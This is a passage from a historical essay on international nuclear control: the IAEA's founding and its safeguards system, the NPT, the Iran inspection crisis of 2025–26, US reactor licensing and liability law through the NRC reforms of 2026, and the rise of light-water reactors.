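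The 1952 proposal arguably came closer to succeeding than the UNAEC talks, because it could have worked between governments that distrusted each other. It was politically weak because it reached the people who could act on it only weeks before a test that the armed services wanted. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with each country monitoring the others from outside their borders.

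## From ownership to safeguards: the International Atomic Energy Agency

When the General Assembly dissolved the UNAEC in January 1952, no major government still expected a world authority to run the uranium mines and reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), established five and a half years later, had a much smaller job. It relies mainly on safeguards, a system of accounting, reports and inspections meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material from declared peaceful use. Governments or companies own and run the plants and keep records of their nuclear material, and inspectors check the records against what they find.

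The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which proposed an Atomic Development Authority in 1946, had rejected inspection of nationally owned plants as inadequate on its own. The IAEA was to attempt such inspection anyway, but only for peaceful assistance it had arranged and for other peaceful work that governments asked it to check. A country with atomic bombs could join, keep them and make more without admitting inspectors.

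### Why Washington tried again in 1953

By the end of 1952 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs. Norway and the Netherlands, which had taken no part in the Manhattan Project, were jointly running a reactor that could make plutonium. The secrecy law of 1946 had not stopped any of this, and American companies had begun to fear losing reactor sales to British and Canadian competitors. Fischer gives these reasons in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, which the agency published for its fortieth anniversary. He helped negotiate the agency's Statute and worked there until the 1980s, so he knew the subject well but was hardly neutral.

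Abolishing the bomb also looked less practical than it had in 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union had been producing fissile material for years, and inspectors could no longer be confident of finding a hidden stock.

President Eisenhower wanted to tell Americans how dangerous the arms race had become, as Oppenheimer's panel on disarmament had urged. His speechwriter's first drafts covered little except the Soviet threat and atomic catastrophe. In September 1953 Eisenhower thought of a more hopeful idea, a common pool of fissile material for peaceful use.

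Eisenhower presented the idea to the General Assembly on 8 December, in the speech known as "Atoms for Peace". He proposed that the governments principally involved, including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international agency. The agency would guard it in a bank and allocate it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. He expected small contributions at first, but thought the work could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection.

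The speech had several purposes. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), an internal draft, credits it with countering the Soviet campaign to ban nuclear weapons, which had been winning support around the world. One of Eisenhower's four stated objectives was to begin reducing the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles. Yet within eight months American diplomats were assuring Moscow that the plan was not meant to control atomic weapons.

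### What became of the bank

Nobody could use the material in the bank to make bombs. If the two large powers deposited material faster than they produced it, their stocks would shrink until neither could destroy the other in a surprise attack. But nothing in the plan limited production, so a government could deposit a small amount and replace it the same month.

The pledges were modest too. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and promised to match whatever other countries gave before July 1960. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20. The American pledge was enough for a hundred bombs of the inefficient Hiroshima design, the Soviet pledge for one, and the British pledge for less than half of one. Between the speech and the agency's founding, the American warhead stockpile grew almost fivefold.

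In November 1954, with the Soviet Union refusing to take part, American officials told the General Assembly that the agency might do better as a clearing house than as a bank. It would match requests with suppliers and hold no material itself. They returned to the idea of a bank once the Soviet Union joined the talks, and the Statute gives the agency full powers to store and distribute fissile material, but the agency hardly ever used them. Many members of Congress preferred that the United States supply friendly countries directly, because it could then choose the customers and apply its own inspections. Uranium also became much less scarce, so few countries needed a bank.

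The agency eventually set up a reserve of low-enriched uranium, kept in Kazakhstan since 2019. The reserve, which is unrelated to disarmament, holds about enough to load one large power reactor and is for countries whose commercial supplies fail.

### Soviet objections and the turn of 1955

The Soviet government answered in January 1954 that it would talk about the agency if every second meeting dealt with a ban on using nuclear weapons. In April Molotov gave John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, a fuller reply, arguing that the small contributions Eisenhower proposed would not reduce the material going into weapons, and that power stations would produce more of it as a by-product. The agency might therefore, he said, increase the world's supply of bomb material while giving the impression that governments were dealing with the problem.

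Molotov was right about the by-product. Gerard Smith, an American official who later led the first strategic arms talks, recalled having to explain to a doubtful Dulles that the Soviet minister understood the technology better than he did. When the Soviets asked how Washington would stop the material from spreading, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found".

Dulles told Molotov on 1 May 1954 that the United States would go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary. That November the Soviet Union stopped demanding a pledge not to use the bomb before it would discuss peaceful uses. On 18 July 1955 it agreed to join the negotiations and promised 50 kilograms of fissionable material. The 587 days between Eisenhower's speech and that agreement made up more than two-fifths of the time it took to found the agency.

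Stalin's death in March 1953 had made Soviet diplomacy more flexible, and it would have been awkward for the Soviet Union to watch an agency full of Western countries from outside. Technical talks in Geneva in August 1955 may also have helped. Experts from six countries, including the Soviet Union, spent several days there discussing how to prevent diversion. According to the State Department's draft history, the Soviet experts showed no enthusiasm for inspection but did not call it impossible. In October the Soviet government accepted a Western draft of the Statute, with amendments, and proposed a staff of inspectors who would work with due regard for national sovereignty.

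### From eight countries to eighty-one

American, British and Canadian officials wrote the draft. In the summer of 1954 the United States had approached Britain and Canada first, then France and four other uranium producers: Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal. These eight countries planned to found the agency themselves and invite others to join afterwards.

American officials knew the group's membership would cause trouble. It had no Latin American member, and only Australia and South Africa represented Asia and Africa. But the officials thought eight countries were already a lot for drafting. At the General Assembly in autumn 1955, governments complained about being handed a finished text. Under this pressure, the eight promised a full conference and added the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India to the group.

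The twelve met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. They kept the structure of the earlier draft, including the unusual power of the Board of Governors. In most United Nations agencies, the conference of all members makes the final decisions. In the IAEA, the Board approves safeguards agreements and decides whether a country has broken one. The General Conference can send a budget back to the Board but can't rewrite it.

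The conference on the Statute opened in New York on 20 September 1956. The twelve countries that had drafted it also wrote the conference rules, which required a two-thirds vote for any amendment and gave delegations until 2 October to propose one. The twelve mostly defended their text together, and it changed little. Eighty-one countries approved it unanimously on 23 October, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, by which time 26 had ratified it. The agency was based in Vienna, on the border between the Western and Soviet spheres.

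### Who would sit on the Board

A seat on the Board gave a country influence over other countries' nuclear programmes and over inspections of its own. All eight members of the original group wanted a permanent seat. The drafters considered weighting votes by each country's contributions, but experts advised that nobody could value these fairly. The drafters also considered naming permanent members, but worried that other countries would soon catch up or that a permanent member might contribute very little.

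India's delegation found the solution. It divided the world into eight regions and described most of the permanent seats by qualification, without naming countries.

| Seats | Who would fill them | Countries the negotiators had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The members most advanced in atomic technology, including uranium production | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada |
| 5 | The most advanced member in each region without one of the first five | Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan, Australia |
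| 2 | Other uranium producers, alternating in pairs | Belgium and Portugal; Czechoslovakia and Poland |
| 1 | A supplier of technical assistance | Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden in turn |
| 10 | Members elected by the General Conference for two years | At least one from each region except North America |

Nine of the twelve negotiating countries could expect to sit on the Board continuously, and the other three every second year. The arrangement served their own interests, but it also kept the countries with the most uranium and expertise inside the agency. The formula could also adjust as countries advanced. The Board now has 35 members, including China in the leading group, and still uses the regional principle. South Africa lost its seat in 1977, during apartheid, and regained it in 1995.

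### India's case against safeguards

India was also the most determined opponent of strong safeguards. Its chief spokesman was Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran its atomic programme. He objected to safeguards on natural uranium because they would bind countries that had to import it but not those with their own mines. He also objected to safeguards that carried over to material produced from the original supply. If a reactor burned safeguarded uranium, the plutonium it produced would come under safeguards, as would any reactor that used that plutonium, and so on, so a country that accepted help only at the start of its programme might never be free of inspectors.

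The complaint about fairness was a good one, and the nuclear powers could not easily answer it because they would accept no inspection of their own weapons plants. But the rule about later generations of nuclear material was hard to give up. Without it, a country could put safeguarded uranium through a reactor, extract the plutonium and use it in a bomb.

The fiercest argument was over spare plutonium. The twelve-nation draft let the agency require a country to deposit any plutonium it had extracted beyond what its reactors needed. Bhabha thought this would put developing countries at the mercy of "23 gentlemen in Vienna". French and Swiss delegates worked out a compromise under which a country could specify the research and reactors it needed plutonium for, deposit only the excess, and get the deposited plutonium back promptly once it had a peaceful use for it. India also won a phrase limiting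 the agency's rights to those relevant to each project. Safeguards on natural uranium and on later generations of material stayed in the Statute.

Meanwhile, Canada agreed in 1956 to provide India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, requiring only a promise of peaceful use and no international inspection. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, which it described as peaceful.

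### What inspectors could do under Article XII

Article XII of the Statute sets out the agency's rights wherever a safeguards agreement makes them relevant. American officials wrote most of it, borrowing from the inspection clauses in their own agreements with other countries. The agency can:

- examine the design of a plant, to make sure that it will serve no military purpose, meets safety standards and leaves room for safeguards;
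- require the operator to keep records and send in reports;
- approve the method of reprocessing, the chemical treatment that extracts plutonium from used fuel;
- require a country to deposit its excess plutonium;
- send inspectors, who have "access at all times to all places and data and to any person" concerned with the safeguarded items.

An inspector who finds a violation reports it to the Director General, who must tell the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the country to correct the violation and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials. Suspending a country's membership takes a vote of the General Conference, on the Board's recommendation.

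The Statute's provision for the deposit of plutonium came closest to the international ownership proposed in 1946, but nobody has put it into practice. Experts from member countries discussed international plutonium storage from 1978 to 1982 but could not agree on a scheme.

The inspectors had sweeping rights on paper, but joining the agency did not subject a country to inspections. It only required the country to pay a share of the running costs. The United States was also unsure whether inspections would work. One American task force estimated that a single medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors, and an idea for marking nuclear material with gamma-ray emitters so that monitors could track it proved impracticable. In 1956, officials in Washington questioned whether they should spread the technology at all before they knew how to police it.

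John Hall, who ran international affairs at the American AEC, argued for continuing Atoms for Peace. He thought abandoning it would embarrass Eisenhower and leave the market to suppliers who cared less about diversion. Fischer agrees, arguing that the spread of nuclear technology could be slowed but not stopped. The British writer Leonard Beaton thought in 1966 that only a social psychologist could explain why countries with such terrible weapons had spread the industry needed to make them. India's explosion supports Beaton, since foreign help plainly made it easier. France and China are weaker evidence, because they had their own reasons to build bombs and did so without Atoms for Peace.

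### Sales that bypassed the agency

Governments began arranging nuclear trade more than two years before the IAEA existed. Congress opened the way to nuclear exports with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and the United States signed its first agreement under the new law with Turkey in May 1955. By the end of 1959 it had agreements with 42 countries. The Soviet Union had 26 by 1968. Senator John Pastore warned that if Moscow got to the "power-starved nations" of Asia first, "we shall have lost the battle".

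Buyers of nuclear fuel and reactors had little reason to go through the agency, because dealing directly with the manufacturer was simpler and cost no more. The agency formally acted as intermediary in a handful of sales, mostly for governments that preferred not to be seen buying from the United States, but the fuel and reactors went straight from the supplier to the customer. Much of its early work was training scientists and promoting the use of radioactive isotopes in medicine and farming.

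The American agreements usually provided for American inspections, which the IAEA might later take over. Soviet agreements required no inspection, but buyers had to promise peaceful use and return the spent fuel, so they could not keep the plutonium in it. A third kind of deal had no real controls. Six days after the conference adopted the Statute, Israel invaded Egypt, followed by Britain and France. The Suez crisis humiliated Britain and France, and around that time France decided to supply Israel with the Dimona reactor and reprocessing technology. Israel used them to make its nuclear weapons.

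Western Europe then set up its own inspectorate. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty founding Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in March 1957, four months before the IAEA's Statute took effect. With American encouragement, they gave Euratom's inspectors nearly the same rights of access as the IAEA's. The United States agreed in 1958 to supply Euratom and let it do its own inspecting, so the IAEA lost six of its most industrialised potential customers. Euratom also became the legal owner of its members' civilian fissile material, which the IAEA could never do. But the members kept an almost unlimited right to use the material, so this fell far short of the international management proposed in 1946.

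### How safeguards grew

The agency adopted its first safeguards rules in 1961, over Soviet and Indian opposition. They covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, too small for most power stations. Soviet resistance faded after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, as Moscow came to share Washington's interest in limiting the number of nuclear powers. The United States also began handing over to the agency the inspections under its bilateral agreements. Those agreements had deprived the agency of work in the 1950s, but the transferred inspections became much of its work in the 1960s.

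Each set of rules has a number from the agency's series of information circulars, or INFCIRCs.

| Year | Rules | What they cover | Where inspectors routinely go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | INFCIRC/26 | Small reactors, by agreement | The reactor concerned |
| 1965–68 | INFCIRC/66 | Reactors of any size, then reprocessing and fuel plants, by agreement | The plants concerned |
| 1971 | INFCIRC/153 | All nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities | Agreed points in declared plants |
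| 1997 | INFCIRC/540, the Additional Protocol | Also research, mines, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges | Other buildings and locations, at short notice |

The biggest change came with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The five promise to pursue disarmament but don't have to admit inspectors, though each has volunteered some civilian plants. The parties made the treaty permanent in 1995. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

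The legal basis for these inspections was partly an afterthought. At the 1956 conference, Thailand, apparently prompted by the United States, proposed letting the agency apply safeguards to any of a country's atomic activities at that country's request. Some delegates thought the idea naive because they believed no sensible government would ask to be inspected. A committee editing the text late one night didn't bother to add a way to recover the cost. Fischer points out that the clause later served as a legal basis for safeguards under the NPT.

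Under INFCIRC/153, the aim is to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material soon enough for governments to respond. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb after allowing for waste. Inspectors draw up a balance for each plant:

*M* = *B* + *R* − *S* − *E*

*B* is the stock at the start of the period, *R* the amount that arrived or was produced, *S* the amount that left or was used up, and *E* the stock measured at the end. *M* is the material unaccounted for. It is rarely zero, because instruments are imperfect and material sticks to pipes. The error is trivial in a small laboratory, but in a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors in such plants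 also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent checks, but the accounts alone could still miss enough plutonium for a bomb.

INFCIRC/153 widened the agency's coverage but narrowed its access. The Statute provides for access to all places at all times, but on routine inspections inspectors now went to agreed "strategic points" where they could measure the flow of declared material. The Board could request a special inspection elsewhere, though inspectors still needed the country to let them in. The narrower access suited industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan, which worried that inspections would expose commercial secrets and give an advantage to uninspected competitors in the nuclear-weapon states.

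Iraq exposed the weakness of inspecting only what a country declares. It had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material. After the Gulf War of 1991, teams with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme, some of it at the same site where the agency carried out routine inspections. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which Oak Ridge had used in 1945 and most experts considered obsolete. The consultants of 1946 had warned that inspectors who checked only declared plants would miss undeclared ones.

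The agency did better in North Korea soon afterwards, where it detected a false declaration. In 1992 its chemists found that plutonium samples did not match North Korea's account of how much it had extracted. The Board asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and the matter went to the Security Council in 1993.

In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. A country that accepts it must describe activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, and let inspectors into more locations, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to remove completely.

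By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had the protocol in force, IAEA figures show. According to an IAEA summary, the agency concluded for 2024 that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in only 75 states. For most of the others, its conclusion covered only the material they had declared. An EU statement to the Board in 2026 again gives the figure as 75, with evaluations under way for 63 more states.

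### Iran since June 2025

Iran was one of the first members of the NPT and has had a safeguards agreement since 1974. It applied the Additional Protocol provisionally for some years but stopped in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, mainly by failing since 2019 to explain traces of undeclared nuclear work at several sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors.

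Until then its accounts had been precise. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report of 4 June 2026, the IAEA estimates that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on the day the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. To reach weapons grade, a plant must remove about 992 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, and about 988 of those had already been removed. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced uranium enriched to this level.

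The agency no longer knows how much of the stock survives or where it is. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025. In September its foreign minister and Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board demanded more information about the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

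The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. Since then inspectors have reached only the Bushehr power station, whose three units are 3 of Iran's 22 declared facilities. Bushehr is one of the places where inspection matters least, because it runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent.

The agency has had to monitor much of the rest by satellite. Pictures taken before the February attacks showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the agency can't tell from them what the vehicles were carrying. It also doesn't know exactly where the new enrichment plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), although diplomats believe it is in the same tunnels.

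Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the United States is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). An inspector who could reassure other governments about the uranium would also reveal its location to anyone who wanted to destroy it, a problem Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control generally. Iran has more reason to fear this after two bombing campaigns than it had before. But the fear can't explain why Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021 or left questions about undeclared sites unanswered for years, and a government hiding material for a bomb would give the same reasons for keeping inspectors out.

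Grossi has told Iran that it can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and in October 2026 he asked for immediate access at a Security Council meeting, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). At the Board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*. The agency's guidelines call for a monthly check on highly enriched uranium, but by November seventeen months had passed without one.

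Article XII requires the Board to report a violation to the Security Council. On 10 June 2026, a year after finding Iran in violation, the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution that still left the timing and content of that report undecided. Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto sanctions, as Gromyko had wanted in 1946, and one of the five had just bombed the plants that the IAEA was asking to inspect.

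## Private reactors, licences and limited liability

The IAEA was founded to inspect a civilian industry that barely existed. Until 1954, no American company could own a power reactor. Eisenhower signed the second Atomic Energy Act on 30 August 1954, eight years after Truman signed the first. The new Act ended the government's monopoly and let companies build and run reactors under licence from the AEC.

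Nobody urgently needed electricity from reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, finds that American officials mostly feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1953 that "power hungry countries" would drift towards Moscow if the Soviet Union won the race for civilian atomic power. Companies told Congress the same year that they could do little while the technical data stayed secret.

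| | Act of 1946 | Act of 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors that make fissile material | Government only | Companies too, under AEC licences of up to 40 years |
| Fissile material | Government property | Government property, which licensees could borrow |
| Patents | None on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissile material | None on inventions useful only for weapons |
| Other countries | No exchange of industrial information until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards | Fuel, reactors and information, under agreements for cooperation |

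The patent rule had a temporary exception because a few firms with years of experience as government contractors could have patented the basic techniques before anyone else got started. For applications filed in the first five years, a period Congress later extended, the AEC could make the owner of an important patent license it to competitors for a reasonable royalty.

A cooperation agreement required the other government to promise not to use American material or equipment for any military purpose or pass it on without permission. These agreements let buyers bypass the IAEA. Ozga (2001) argues in *The Principles of Nuclear Control* that governments knew such compromises would weaken international control but thought an imperfect system better than none.

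Under the rule on fissile material, a company could own a power station but not the uranium inside it. Congress allowed private ownership of the material in August 1964. From then on the government relied on licences and inspections to control civilian material.

Few companies rushed to build reactors. In January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for them and to waive its fuel charges for seven years, and by August five companies or groups had announced plans. Democrats on the Joint Committee wanted the government itself to build six pilot plants, each of a different design. Congress narrowly defeated their bill in 1956, but the threat of another put the AEC under pressure to show that private industry was making progress.

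### One agency with two duties

Congress had told the AEC to encourage the nuclear industry and also to protect the public from it. Giving both duties to the same commissioners created a conflict, because a safety decision strict enough to protect a city could delay a reactor they were supposed to promote. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

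The licensing procedure left a lot to the AEC's judgement. A company first applied for a construction permit, which the AEC could grant if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not create undue risk. Open questions could wait until the company asked for a second licence to load fuel and operate. The AEC's staff reviewed each application, and so did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. The AEC had a decent reason for working this way, because engineers had little experience of power reactors and rules detailed enough to settle every question in advance would have been guesswork.

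In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, designed to make more fissile material than it used, and engineers knew much less about this type than about water-cooled reactors. The advisory committee reported that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to assure that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. It also doubted that the group could answer the open questions on schedule, and urged the AEC to do more experiments.

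The AEC did not release this report. In June, Lewis Strauss, by then its chairman, told a congressional hearing that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC was still considering the permit. Murray revealed the advisers' doubts at the hearing the next day. When the Joint Committee asked for the report, the AEC offered it only if the committee kept it confidential, and it refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy.

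The AEC's own staff were more optimistic, because the company had promised to do tests. On 2 August the commissioners approved a "conditional" permit by three votes to one, with Murray opposed. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

Vance's explanation is unusually good evidence of the conflict, because he was weighing safety near two cities against the timetable of a programme he also ran. In the AEC's defence, the permit didn't allow anyone to load fuel. But the AEC would have found it hard to refuse an operating licence later, because the company would have spent tens of millions of dollars by then and the AEC would have been defending its own earlier decision. Labour unions challenged the permit in court, and in 1961 the Supreme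 Court upheld the two-step procedure.

The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt and the plant contained the damage. The risk the commissioners took with public safety turned out well, but one reactor that ran for only a few years is little evidence of whether the risk was reasonable.

Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, had his staff study whether to split the AEC. They advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Anderson settled for smaller reforms: a legal basis for the advisory committee, publication of its reports on licences, and a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all of them, but he attached them to a bill that it badly wanted.

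### Who would pay for an accident

That bill became the Price-Anderson Act, which Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1957. Private insurers were offering up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get, but the reactor companies thought this was far too little. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a power station near Chicago unless the government helped.

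The AEC had published its own estimate of the danger in March, in a report known as WASH-740. The report's worst case for a bad accident at a large reactor about 30 miles from a city was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Under the Act, private insurance paid first and the government then covered up to $500 million more. Nobody was liable for damage beyond $560 million, although Congress could vote additional money. The calculations below apply these limits to three accidents, the first two invented.

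| Damage | Private insurers pay | Government pays | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $40 million | 0 | 0 |
| $300 million | $60 million | $240 million | 0 |
| $7 billion | $60 million | $500 million | $6.44 billion |

In the worst case, victims were guaranteed compensation for about 8 per cent of their property losses, with nothing extra for deaths and injuries. The AEC had at first opposed setting a limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. Walker and Wellock report that Anderson chose $500 million "rather arbitrarily", to avoid giving the industry unlimited indemnity.

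WASH-740 put the chance of a major accident between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. For a $7 billion accident, that gives an expected loss of between $7 and $70,000 a year, a range too wide for setting a premium. The government charged reactor owners $30 a year per megawatt of heat, or $15,000 for the reactor in the study. Even at odds of one in 100,000, the expected loss on its $500 million of cover was only $5,000 a year, so on the AEC's figures the cover was profitable. Insurers sensibly turned down this business, either because they didn't believe the odds or because they couldn't survive a single loss that large.

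Congress intended the Act to last ten years, until the industry had enough of a safety record to buy ordinary insurance. It has since renewed the Act for long terms five times, in 1965, 1975, 1988, 2005 and 2024, and added some short extensions. The Act now runs until the end of 2065. The 1975 renewal began to shift the second layer of cover from the government to the industry. After a large accident, every reactor owner in the country would now have to contribute, and these contributions and private insurance would together provide roughly $16 billion. The 1957 damage estimate of $7 billion is worth about $80 billion today, so the cover has grown from 8 per cent of the estimate to about 20 per cent. The worst American accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million.

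The liability limit is still a subsidy, because owners don't pay to insure against the largest accidents. Supporters answer that victims get a guaranteed fund and, in a serious accident, don't have to prove negligence. Congress could have provided both benefits without a limit.

### From the AEC to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The AEC kept both duties for another seventeen years. In the early 1970s critics, including some of its own scientists, accused it of playing down doubts about emergency cooling systems. The oil crisis of 1973 also made the White House want a single agency for energy research. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. Weapons, research and promotion went to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

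The NRC has five commissioners. By statute, a president could remove one only for a failing such as neglect of duty, and the same wording had protected the first members of the AEC. The NRC did not inherit the AEC's duty to promote nuclear power, but critics came to think it too slow. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy, much as Libby had wanted in 1955.

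President Donald Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with four orders on nuclear energy. Under *Executive Order 14300* (2025), the NRC must set itself deadlines of 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. It must also cut staff and create a fast route for small reactors. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* says the order directs the agency "to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development".

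The results began to arrive in 2026. In July the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). The first major change to become final lets companies support an application with test data from demonstration reactors run by the Energy and War departments. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that companies must still prove that the commercial plant meets the NRC's requirements and explain how it differs from the demonstration reactor. Another rule, issued on 30 October, is meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months. In November the NRC narrowed the work of the advisory committee that had doubted the Fermi reactor. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) says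 the committee will concentrate on safety-significant questions, including "truly novel or noteworthy" designs, a category that would certainly have included the Fermi reactor.

The NRC's commissioners have probably also lost their legal protection against dismissal. Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and overruled its 1935 decision. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) reads the ruling as covering the NRC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court ruled on only one agency, but considers similar protections elsewhere to be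 "on precarious legal footing".

That caution is legally correct, but it's hard to see how the NRC would be exempt from the ruling. The Court counted writing binding rules and judging cases in-house as executive work, and the NRC does both. On the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection because of the bank's distinct history, which the NRC doesn't share. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

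Promotion and regulation are still in separate agencies, but a president who wants reactors quickly can now probably dismiss a commissioner who votes the way Murray did. The majority answers that voters can hold a president responsible for such decisions. That is true, but a reactor may run for decades after the president who hurried it has left office.

### How one reactor design took over

More than four-fifths of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors. Ordinary water cools them and slows the neutrons, which makes the neutrons more likely to split uranium-235. Water also absorbs some neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched. Graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorb fewer, so reactors that use them can run on natural uranium. Britain and France began with graphite and Canada with heavy water. The United States already had enrichment plants,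 built for bombs.

The economist Robin Cowan argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light-water reactors became dominant largely because the US Navy adopted them early and developed them heavily. The Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme, chose one cooled by pressurised water. The first nuclear submarine went to sea in January 1955. When the AEC wanted a power station quickly, it gave the job to Rickover's group, which adapted a reactor design intended for an aircraft carrier. The station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began producing electricity in December 1957.

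Cowan's explanation relies on increasing returns, meaning that a technology improves as more people adopt it. Suppose the cost of a reactor falls by 10 per cent each time the number built doubles. The first reactor of design A costs 100 and the first of design B costs 90. If the Navy and the government have paid for sixteen of A, its price has fallen to about 66 (100 × 0.9⁴). A utility will then buy A rather than pay 90 for B, which makes A cheaper still. Building sixteen of B would have cut its price to about 59, but no single buyer gains by paying for the early ones.

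General Electric and Westinghouse also subsidised early light-water plants by selling them at fixed prices, and lost heavily on fourteen of them, according to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017). The low prices persuaded utilities that the design was cheap, and they had ordered most of the plants before anyone had real cost figures.

This evidence only partly supports Cowan. Utilities ordered many light-water reactors before the design's merits were known, as he would expect. But American reactors became more expensive in the 1970s, so some of the savings from experience that are supposed to drive lock-in did not exist. Utilities seem to have committed to light water because of what they expected to learn from experience.

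Light water may also have won on merit. A light-water reactor produces a lot of power from a small vessel, which suits a utility as well as a submarine. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* quotes a history by Bupp and Derian, who note that Britain and France promoted gas-cooled graphite reactors for fifteen years and still lost the market. Their last sale was in 1967. The Soviet Union, which had no reason to follow the US Navy, developed its own pressurised-water reactors. The claim that other designs were better rests on estimates for reactors that nobody has built in comparable numbers.

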